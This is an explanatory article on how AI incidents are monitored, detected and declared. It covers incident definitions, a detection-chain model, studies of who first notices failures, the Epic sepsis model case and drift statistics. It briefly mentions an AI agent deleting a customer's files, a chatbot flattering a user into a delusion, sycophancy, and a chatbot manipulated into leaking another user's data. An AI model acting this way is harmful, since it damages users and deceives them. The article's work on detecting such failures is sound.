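# Monitoring and detection as a precondition for declaring AI incidents

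## What it means to detect and declare an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a lending model may reject applicants who qualify for a loan, a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice, or a fraudster may use a chatbot to write convincing messages. An AI agent, a program that uses tools such as a browser or command line to carry out tasks by itself, may delete a customer's files. Organisations that build or use these systems often have a plan for incidents that sets out who takes charge, what to switch off and whom to inform. Declaring an incident means deciding that one is under way, which puts the plan into effect. Someone has to detect the problem before anyone can declare it an incident.

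Incident response developed in computer security, where incidents typically involve an attacker, but AI systems can cause harm without one. O'Reilly's *What to Do When AI Fails* (2020) described incident response as well developed in security but without a clear counterpart in AI. Guides, databases and laws have since partly filled that gap, though they define "incident" differently.

### What counts as an incident

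A widely adopted definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). Four kinds of harm qualify: injury or harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The word "indirectly" makes the definition broad, since it can cover harm that results when a clerk acts on a model's bad advice. But the harm must have happened. The OECD calls an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm an AI hazard.

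Other definitions include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how its editors decide what counts as near harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts because something outside the system prevented an injury. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the editors would usually leave the case out because a built-in safeguard worked. This rule makes sense for an archive, but a factory that used it in its own incident process would miss a useful warning about the robot.

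Laws differ in the same way. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU's AI Act defines serious incidents mainly by realised harm, while California's SB 53 also covers some events that only raise risk. Under a harm-based definition, an organisation has to find out what happened to the people affected, and it may have no data about them. If near misses count, it can act on the system's behaviour alone, but it has many more events to review. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect data on near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

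Monitoring is collecting and measuring information about an AI system while it is in use. Detection is recognising, from that information or from an outside report, that an incident may have occurred. A signal is the observation that prompts this recognition, such as an alert, a complaint or a shift in a metric. Most signals turn out to be harmless, so someone has to triage them, which means separating false alarms from real problems and ranking the real ones by severity.

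### Where declaration sits in the response lifecycle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard guide to incident response in computer security, Special Publication 800-61. Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced an older circular model with six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which includes setting policy, understanding risks and putting safeguards in place, such as the logs that later analysis will need. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons from all six should feed back into preparation as they arise, rather than after the incident is over.

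In the guide, Detect narrows a very large number of events down to a few incidents. An event is anything observable that involves computing assets, such as a login, and an adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident is an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or information systems without lawful authority, or that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, laws or security policies. Analysts filter and correlate adverse events, compare them with criteria the organisation has written in advance, and declare an incident when the criteria are met. Declaring an incident completes Detect and starts the response plan under Respond.

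Nelson and colleagues place the triage of incident reports under Respond, whereas Sidhu and colleagues treat its first round, separating false positives from genuine incidents, as part of detection. The second arrangement is more useful for AI systems because so much can go wrong between an alert and a declaration.

The order of steps carries over to AI well enough, but the criteria carry over less easily. For example, a chatbot that flatters a user into a delusion involves no intruder and may not breach any security policy. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the guidance as written for cybersecurity incidents, and Japan's AI safety institute (AISI) considers it inadequate for situations unique to AI. In its slides, NIST lists hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among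 its AI scenarios, and leaves open whether the existing guidance is sufficient. An organisation that adopts the lifecycle still has to write its own criteria for such failures.

### Why AI failures are harder to notice than outages

When an online service goes down, requests fail, and software can count the failures. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) reproduces a monitor from Microsoft's cloud that raises a high-severity incident if more than 4% of calls fail over 60 minutes. This kind of monitor doesn't count a language model's wrong answers as failures, because a call can succeed even when the answer is wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives the example of an attacker who manipulates a chatbot into revealing another user's data. The request still gets the response code 200, which web servers return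 for success.

Such failures make up a substantial minority of serious failures. In Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024, Chen and colleagues classed 14.5% of the high-severity generative AI incidents they analysed as "invalid inference", meaning the service returned a bad result without reporting an error. The true share may well be higher, since the records include only incidents that someone noticed.

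Language models also make detection harder because they can turn an error into readable text. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant, built from roughly 40 scheduled jobs, in which a logging bug saved a web error page in place of the day's news signals. The model downstream wrote an industry analysis about a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest. No detector fired and every test passed. Wu calls this "fail-plausible". The 22 incidents in the study went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. All of them come from one system with one human operator, and Wu selected them for having a silent phase, so they show that such failures happen and how long they can last, but not how common they are elsewhere.

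Variation in a model's output makes incidents harder still to detect. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* explains that conventional incident response assumes the same input gives the same output, so an engineer can replay a failure and confirm the repair. A model may answer a question badly once and well the next nine times. Some errors are also normal. O'Reilly described wrong results as expected features of machine learning, though they would be bugs in ordinary software. A single bad answer therefore proves little, and reviewers need to track the error rate, which requires checking many answers. Suppose that a model is normally wrong 2% of the time, that the figure rises to 3%, and that a reviewer checks 100 answers a day. The reviewer would now expect three errors a day instead of two, but three or more would turn up on about a third of ordinary days anyway. Detecting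 the rise four times out of five, with a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm, takes roughly 1,400 checked answers, or two weeks of work.

This assumes that the reviewer can tell which answers are wrong, but often nobody can. Checking a model's output requires ground truth, meaning the correct answers or real outcomes, and for many uses it comes late or never. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only over the life of the loan, and it may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

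An AI incident may not come from a faulty line of code. A model's accuracy can fall without any change to the software, because its inputs drift away from the data it learned from. Microsoft attributes bad behaviour to interactions between training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's context, which an investigation may narrow down without isolating a single defect. Even when there is a definite cause, it is often outside the code. Code bugs accounted for only 21.5% of the incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed in depth, fewer than infrastructure or configuration problems. The infrastructure problems included faulty processors that made models produce gibberish. A team that insists on knowing the cause before declaring an incident can therefore delay the declaration for a long time.

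### The detection chain

Between an event and its declaration lie four steps, and an incident can drop out at any of them:

P(declared) = P(recorded) × P(flagged if recorded) × P(reviewed if flagged) × P(declared if reviewed)

An event is recorded if it leaves a trace in data the organisation holds, such as a log entry or a stored conversation. It is flagged if a monitor picks out that trace, reviewed if a person examines what the monitor flagged, and declared if someone with the authority to do so treats it as an incident. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so the formula does not assume the steps are independent. The figures below are invented for illustration.

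| Case | Recorded | Flagged | Reviewed | Declared | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.39 |
| Every reviewed incident declared | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| Better monitor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Better monitor, swamped reviewers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 |

The organisation declares fewer than four in ten of its incidents, even though none of the starting figures looks alarming. Perfect decisions at the final step would raise that share to 0.49, whereas raising the flagging rate to 0.9 would bring it to 0.58. Because the factors multiply, improving one from p to q multiplies the result by q/p, so the lowest factor offers the largest possible gain.

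The flagging rate is the monitor's recall, the share of real problems that it flags. The easy way to raise recall is to make the monitor more sensitive, but that also raises its false positive rate, the share of harmless events that it flags. If ten of 100,000 interactions are real problems, a monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1% flags nine of the ten, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged events that are real problems, is below 1%. If reviewers fall behind and get to only 60% of the real problems that were flagged, the entire gain from the better monitor is lost, as the last row shows.

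If any factor is zero, the product is zero. Wu, for example, discovered 67 automated checks that had been executing empty strings for months and so could not have flagged anything. An average recall can also hide a zero for some types of incident. A recall of 0.6 might mean that the monitor catches 90% of two-thirds of all incidents and none of the remaining third. This could happen if the monitor looks for abusive language and the remaining third are polite, wrong answers. That third is a monitoring gap, and the organisation's own chain never produces a declaration for it.

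The other steps can fail for different reasons. Privacy rules may keep conversations out of the logs. Sidhu and colleagues note that signals are often scattered across the model's developer, cloud companies and the businesses that build on the model, so none of them sees everything. Declaration depends on the written criteria, and even careful reviewers cannot make up for criteria that leave out the kind of harm they are reviewing. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested an eight-criterion framework on ten real and constructed incidents and identified design patterns that lead to systematic under-detection.

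### What delay costs

The timing of detection also matters, although the chain covers only whether an incident is caught. If a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a day, and the organisation needs 30 days to detect the problem and one more to contain it, the total is 31,000 wrong decisions. Halving the detection time would prevent 15,000 of them, while halving the containment time would prevent only 500.

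Microsoft recommends that at least one containment measure be ready to carry out within 60 minutes of a declaration. That is good advice, but here it would save only about 960 decisions, because the hour begins after a month of damage. Each day spent arguing over whether to declare adds another 1,000 decisions, just as each day of not noticing does. Faster repair is the better investment when, for example, a monitor catches an outage in five minutes and the repair takes four hours. AI failures that produce no error message tend to be more like the incident here, with a long period of damage before the declaration.

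### The precondition and its two limits

An organisation can declare an AI incident only after someone has noticed a sign of it and that sign has reached a person with the authority to declare. That person may still decide against declaring. Monitoring is therefore nearly, but not exactly, a precondition for declaring an incident.

A customer, a journalist, a researcher or the police may notice an incident before the organisation does. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations give outsiders a way to report possible incidents and take the reports seriously. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when the effects of a harm are spread thinly over many people, neither the developer nor the business using the system may be able to see them, so detection relies entirely on those affected. Declaring an incident therefore requires that someone detect it, usually but not necessarily through the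 organisation's own monitoring.

An outside report skips the recording and flagging steps of the chain. In the starting case above, the organisation's monitors bring 54% of incidents to a reviewer's queue. If outsiders report half of the rest, the queue receives 77%, and with review and declaration unchanged, the share of incidents declared rises from 39% to 55%. This is nearly as high as the share declared with the better monitor. Outside reports can lead to declarations even when the monitors flag nothing, though usually only after the harm has reached someone. They cannot make up for failures in review or declaration, because someone still has to read a complaint, just as they would an alert.

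Detection does not require proof. Nelson and colleagues advise applying the incident criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity, and their definition of an incident includes imminent harm. An organisation can therefore declare an incident on suspicion, contain the problem, and establish the facts afterwards. This fits awkwardly with a definition like the OECD's, under which an event without harm is not an incident, and an organisation that declares early will sometimes have to withdraw the declaration. When a system makes 1,000 wrong decisions a day, declaring early is often still worthwhile. But even the most cautious organisation needs some signal before it can suspect an incident.

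## Who notices AI incidents first: evidence from two sets of records

Outside reports matter most when organisations often miss their own AI incidents. Public archives and companies' internal logs both provide evidence of how often this happens, but the two seem to conflict. Of 480 incidents in a public database, outsiders revealed 95%. In Microsoft's internal records on its generative AI services, people reported 38% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

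### The 480 public incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) looked for evidence of the monitoring and reporting that regulators ask for when AI systems fail. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and limited the study to 2020–2026. Screening for relevance, partly automated and partly manual, left 1,123 incidents. Removing malicious misuse and pure misinformation reduced these to 568. Two rounds of manual review then removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases that didn't fit, leaving 480.

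The study excluded cases of misuse and misinformation, which made up almost half of its remaining records, so the 95% figure doesn't cover fraudsters or hackers who use AI. It's hard to guess whether including those cases would have raised or lowered the figure. An AI company can spot a suspicious account in its own logs, but the victim of a deepfake scam is usually the first to notice it.

Mumtaz and colleagues used software to score each incident against nine provisions from the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary risk management framework from NIST. The software searched the incident reports and their metadata for evidence. For example, words about a recall, suspension or shutdown counted towards NIST's provision on withdrawing a system. It then rated each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence. They leave it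 to future research to check these scores against expert judgement.

Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5.0%. The other 456 came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases. However, a news article usually shows who made a problem public, not necessarily who noticed it first. A company that knew about a fault for months and kept quiet would probably count here as having missed it.

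### Does internal monitoring go with better compliance?

Mumtaz and colleagues gave the most weight to a comparison of compliance with Article 72 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after release. They rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partially compliant, compared with about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). If detection and compliance were unrelated, the probability of a gap this large would be below 0.001 (Fisher's exact test).

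The researchers name three weaknesses in their evidence. The internally detected group is small. Organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in general, so monitoring may not be the cause of the difference. The database also probably omits many problems that companies found and fixed before anyone else heard of them.

The small sample is the least serious of these problems. The 95% confidence interval for 21 out of 24 is about 68% to 97%, and even the lower end is far above 5.3%.

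The scoring is a bigger problem because it makes the result partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues based the Article 72 score on monitoring keywords and on the detection method itself, so an incident caught by internal monitoring got a higher score partly because of how it was caught. The keywords aren't much of an independent check either, since an article about a company whose monitoring caught a fault will probably contain the word "monitoring". A low p-value doesn't resolve this, because the test only rules out chance, and the difference in scores may come from the scoring rule.

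The circularity could account for nearly all of the difference. If the internally detected incidents had passed at the same 5.3% rate as the rest, about one of the 24 would have passed instead of 21.

Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 95.8% of internally detected incidents showed high or moderate alignment with the NIST framework, compared with 58.1% of the others. They treat this as independent support, but the NIST and Article 72 scores probably rest on much the same evidence. The NIST score also includes ongoing monitoring, for which the study found evidence in 9.4% of all incidents. The same share (45 of 480) was at least partially compliant with Article 72.

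The EU adopted the AI Act only in June 2024, so for an incident from 2021, "compliant" can only mean that the organisation did something like what the Act would later require.

The study recommends continuous monitoring as the highest-impact intervention, but warns that its comparison doesn't show cause and effect. The recommendation may well be right, but the Article 72 result gives it little support. The simpler count of 24 against 456 is more reliable, as a description of what is in the database.

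### What Microsoft's monitors missed

Chen and colleagues collected hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI from Microsoft's internal incident management system, and an equal number from its other cloud services. The paper omits the exact counts because of company policy. They used only incidents that engineers had mitigated or resolved.

People, including Microsoft's own engineers as well as customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for the other services. A higher share of the incidents reported by monitors were false alarms for generative AI (11.0%) than for the other services (3.8%). Excluding false alarms from both people and monitors barely changes people's share of the generative AI incidents, which becomes about 39%.

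When a model returned a bad answer without raising an error, users often had to report it. Chen and colleagues list three ways to catch such answers automatically: asking the model to judge its own output, training a second model on human-labelled examples, and asking the same question several times to see whether the answers agree. They considered none of these cheap or fully effective.

Chen and colleagues also blame the immaturity of the services and their monitors. Nearly half of the generative AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of service. The generative AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services. They take this as a sign that the monitors lacked variety, although a few monitors that fire constantly would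 produce the same ratio.

More recent records from Microsoft show that monitors can miss even failures that produce errors. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyses all 156 high-severity incidents on a platform that runs large language models, from April to June 2025. Every incident produced an error code, most often 500, which means that the server failed, but automated alerts caught only 115 of them (74%) before a customer reported a problem. The researchers mention endpoints with little traffic and overly permissive thresholds among the reasons for late detection. The dataset doesn't include wrong answers delivered under a success code.

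### How much longer detection takes without a monitor

Chen and colleagues report the time to mitigate incidents but not the time to detect them. Mitigation took an average of 1.12 units for generative AI incidents and 0.65 for others, in a unit the company doesn't disclose. The best available detection times come from an older study of Microsoft's ordinary cloud services.

Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, studied incidents from more than 300 services in 2022. Monitors detected 96.7% of all incidents. On average, excluding the most extreme 5% at each end, incidents reported by customers took about 10.7 times as long to detect as those caught by monitors, and incidents reported by engineers took about 10 times as long. In about a tenth of the customer-reported cases, detection took more than 46 times the monitors' average.

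Monitors tend to catch obvious failures, which people would have noticed fairly soon anyway, and miss subtle ones, which customers then find. Faster detection of monitored incidents therefore does not show that adding a monitor makes detection ten times faster. The most common cause of missed or late detection was that nobody had set up an alert for the situation, even though the necessary data existed. This accounted for 40% of the 579 repairs that Ganatra and colleagues classified. In another 18%, the data was missing or inadequate.

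| Study | Records | Period | Share not first caught by monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumtaz and colleagues | 480 public AI incidents | 2020–2026 | 95.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft's generative AI services | 2020–2024 | 38.3% |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 severe failures on a Microsoft AI platform | April–June 2025 | 26% |
| Chen and colleagues | Microsoft's other cloud services | 2020–2024 | 13.7% |
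| Ganatra and colleagues | More than 300 Microsoft cloud services | 2022 | 3.3% |

Even within one company, the share varies widely with the services and the severity of the incidents, so the drop from 38.3% to 26% isn't evidence that Microsoft's monitoring improved.

### How an incident gets into the records

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through to appear in a public database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm and recognise that an AI system failed. A record of the harm has to survive and reach a person who reports it. The database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. Biases at each filter multiply, much like the probabilities in the detection chain.

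A shocking, viral answer from an American chatbot easily passes all six. Mengesha and colleagues contrast it with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone identifying the pattern.

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in reports. It had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues described it, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) says that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database, and that almost all the reports are in English. Large companies get a disproportionate share of the attention, according to *Whose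 Risks Count?* (2026), which compared AI incidents with corporate risk disclosures.

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report its collisions, which allows a rare check on how the data depend on who notices incidents. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), assigned each month to a phase, such as "no evidenced occurrence", once using the AI Incident Database and once using the mandatory reports. The two sets of phases matched in only 15.3% of the 85 months that both records covered. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.062. Self-driving cars get plenty of press coverage, so the database is unlikely to do better on subjects that get less.

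The database has almost no records of some harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and found two incidents for 2024. Using figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, they estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in the United States that year. The estimate relies on the big assumption that other chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users. But even if it is a hundred times too high, the true number would be about 24,000, far more than the two incidents in the database.

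Internal records have a different bias. A failure enters Microsoft's system when a monitor raises an alert or someone reports it to the company. If another business builds a hiring tool on a Microsoft model and the tool wrongly rejects an applicant, that applicant has little reason to complain to Microsoft and may not know that AI was involved. The records also contain many failures that wouldn't count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition. Most of the severe generative AI incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely were failed deployments or degraded performance, and a slow service doesn't necessarily harm anyone.

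*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which built an index of AI incidents from company disclosures, warns that companies that invest more in detection uncover more violations. A company with few recorded incidents may therefore have safe systems, or it may not be looking for violations.

### Why 95% and 38% don't conflict

Journalists don't hear about problems that a company catches early and fixes quietly, so public databases contain mostly problems that organisations missed. Internal records contain what organisations logged, including every problem their monitors detected.

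One set of incidents could produce both figures. Suppose monitors catch 620 of 1,000 incidents and outsiders report the other 380. About three (0.5%) of the incidents that monitors caught become public, as do 57 (15%) of those that outsiders reported. Outsiders therefore noticed 95% of the 60 incidents in the public database. For this to happen, an incident must be 30 times as likely to become public if an outsider noticed it first. Nobody has measured that ratio, but it isn't implausible.

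The example leaves out two differences between the studies: they covered mostly different failures, and they drew the line between detectors in different places. An incident counts toward the 38.3% if a Microsoft engineer notices a strange answer, though the engineer is hardly an outsider in the way that a journalist is. The share of generative AI incidents that reached Microsoft from outside must therefore be lower than 38.3%, but Chen and colleagues don't say by how much.

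Neither study can measure how many incidents went undetected. If another 1,000 incidents in the example had gone unnoticed, the monitors would have caught 31% of the total instead of 62%, but the company's logs and the public database would be the same. The 61.7% of generative AI incidents that Microsoft's monitors reported is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share that they caught first. A company can find out how far the true share falls below that limit only by looking for failures that nobody has reported.

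## A hospital sepsis alarm and the detection of model drift

Researchers at the University of Michigan found failures of this kind in the Epic Sepsis Model, an AI system used at their own hospital. The model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe and often fatal response to infection. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In spring 2020 its alerts multiplied as COVID-19 spread, and Michigan switched them off after nurses complained. A year later, researchers showed that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even before the pandemic. Statistical tests for drift can detect a change like the one in 2020, but they can't show that a model performed poorly from the start.

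### The alerts that nurses reported

The original version of the model is a logistic regression, a fairly simple formula that turns data from a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. At Michigan, a score of six or more triggered an alert.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, because nurses had reported that there were too many. The hospital's governing committee for clinical AI made the decision. The committee's chair co-wrote *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal that attributed the spurious alerts to changes in the patient population. The letter argued that these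 changes had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". A fever that would once have suggested a bacterial infection might now come from the virus.

Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, while alerts per day rose from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert therefore more than doubled, from 9% to 21%.

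Part of that rise came from the drop in patient numbers. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would still have gone up to 14%. The rest came from 410 extra alerts a day. Nobody checked how many of these were correct, so the count doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. The remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been right.

Michigan's committee acted before anyone had settled this question. That was reasonable, because even correct alerts do little good when nurses have no time to respond, and hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

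### A weakness older than the pandemic

A study of old records revealed the larger problem. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 Michigan patients over 38,455 hospitalisations. These took place between December 2018 and October 2019, so the pandemic can't have affected the result.

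Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them. Its recall, which medical researchers call sensitivity, was 33%. The model generated alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 12% involved sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in good time, the group that an alert could have helped most.

The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to different definitions. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used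 a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored scores recorded after a clinician intervened.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020 and showed that its measured performance depends heavily on which scores are counted.

| Scores included | AUC | Recall | Precision |
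|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs included antibiotics, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Its accuracy may have been lower then partly because a hospital has little data on a patient early in a stay. Even so, a nurse has little use for an alert about a patient whom a doctor is already treating.

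The hospital had been calculating these scores since October 2018, so more than two years passed before the weakness appeared in print. Researchers found it by matching stored scores to outcomes, rather than through an automated alarm or a report from Epic. The AI Incident Database lists the case as Incident 123 and includes Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* (2021) among its reports. The discovery is hard to classify as the work of insiders or outsiders, because the researchers worked for the deployer but not for the provider, Epic.

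### Data drift, concept drift and weak models

Let x stand for a model's inputs, such as a patient's temperature and blood tests, and y for the correct answer, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. The probability of seeing a given pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, as when more patients arrive with a fever. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the chance of each answer for a given input, as when patients with the same fever become less likely to have sepsis. If the letter's explanation is right, Michigan had both in spring 2020.

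Either kind can occur alone. Finlayson and colleagues list common causes, such as a merger that brings rural patients into an urban hospital, which changes the inputs. They also mention statins, which lower cholesterol. A model built before they were widely used can overestimate the risk of heart disease, because patients with the same characteristics now have fewer heart attacks.

A model can be weak from the start without any change in either term. Drift tests compare recent data with data from a reference period, and a model that misses 67% of cases in both periods hasn't drifted. A comparison with Epic's development data, which came from three other healthcare organisations, might have shown that Michigan's patients were different, but it wouldn't have exposed the problem with the billing codes. To find that kind of weakness, a hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes and judge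 the result against a standard set in advance.

### Comparing inputs with a reference

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test looks for data drift in one numerical input at a time. For every possible value, it takes the share of reference patients at or below that value and the share of recent patients at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

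If 90% of reference patients had a temperature of 38°C or less, compared with 75% of recent patients, D is at least 0.15. With n patients in each group, the usual test raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.19 for 100 patients and 0.14 for 200. This gap is therefore enough to trigger an alarm with 200 patients in each group, but not with 100. With 10,000, a gap of two percentage points is enough, even if it doesn't affect the model's accuracy.

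The population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, sorts the input into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here "expected" is a bin's share of the reference data and "actual" is its share of the current data. The following example uses invented shares for body temperature.

| Temperature | Expected | Actual | Contribution to PSI |
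|---|---|---|---|
| Below 37°C | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.6) = 0.102 |
| 37–38°C | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Above 38°C | 20% | 40% | 0.20 × ln(2) = 0.139 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.241 |

The total, 0.24, is just under the usual alarm level of 0.25, even though the share of patients with a fever has doubled. Some teams set the level at 0.2 and would get an alarm.

Now suppose that the shares stay at 50%, 30% and 20%, but the proportion of feverish patients who have sepsis falls from 30% to 10%. This is pure concept drift. Every "actual − expected" is zero, so the PSI and D are both zero. Yet if the model alerts on every patient with a fever, its precision has dropped from 30% to 10%. Counting alerts wouldn't reveal the drift either, because the same inputs produce the same number of alerts. The hospital can detect it only by finding out which patients had sepsis.

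False alarms are also a problem. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a standard dataset with no drift. With an alarm level of 0.2, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on about 12 days at 150 records, and on none at 300. This pattern follows from the formula. When the reference data are plentiful, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly (number of bins − 1) / (number of records) for each input. With ten bins and 50 records, that is 0.18, almost at the alarm level.

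The KS test raised a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30, whatever the number of records. That rate is suspiciously low, since a single daily test at the usual 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days by chance. Singh's results are more convincing as a warning about the PSI in small samples than as a recommendation of the KS test.

### Tracking a metric over time

A hospital can also follow one number from week to week. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the amounts by which the number exceeds its target, so that several small excesses can trigger an alarm together:

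S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − target − allowance)

S_t is the running total in week t, and x_t is that week's measurement. The allowance keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the total can't fall below zero. An alarm goes off when the total passes a set limit.

The weekly figures from Wong, Cao and colleagues allow a rough test of how this would have worked in 2020. The test uses the share of patients with an alert, a target of 9%, an allowance of 0.5 percentage points and a limit of 2. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the total never rises above 0.1, and it is zero in the week of the first case. A week later, the share is 10.6% and the total reaches 1.1. The following week, the share jumps to 15.2% and the total reaches 6.8, which sets off the alarm.

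That is about three weeks after the first case, and at most about a week before Michigan paused its alerts. The nurses noticed the change almost as soon as the chart would have shown it. Daily figures from a single hospital might have given an earlier warning, but they would have been noisier. The chart would only have shown that alerts had become more common, which the nurses already knew.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends CUSUM charts for small, gradual shifts, which methods that compare time windows tend to miss. In the example above, a share that settled at 10% would add half a point to the chart's running total each week and set off the alarm in the fifth week, although no single week would look unusual.

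Medical models do decline this slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a different sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 and applied to patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. Staff are unlikely to notice a decline spread over almost a decade, especially as few of them will have worked there the whole time.

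### Waiting for ground truth

A CUSUM chart can track recall or precision directly once a hospital knows the outcomes. The hospital stores each prediction with its date, waits for the outcome, matches the two and calculates the metric. The calculation should include only patients whose full prediction period has passed. If a model predicts death within 30 days, after five days the hospital knows about some deaths but can't yet confirm that any patient survived the 30 days, so an early calculation would overstate the death rate.

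The wait adds to the time to detect. If a model deteriorates today, the hospital won't know the 30-day outcomes of today's patients for a month, and it then needs enough of them to tell a real decline from chance. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, suggest also checking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival. This would warn of many problems sooner, but could miss one that affects only later deaths.

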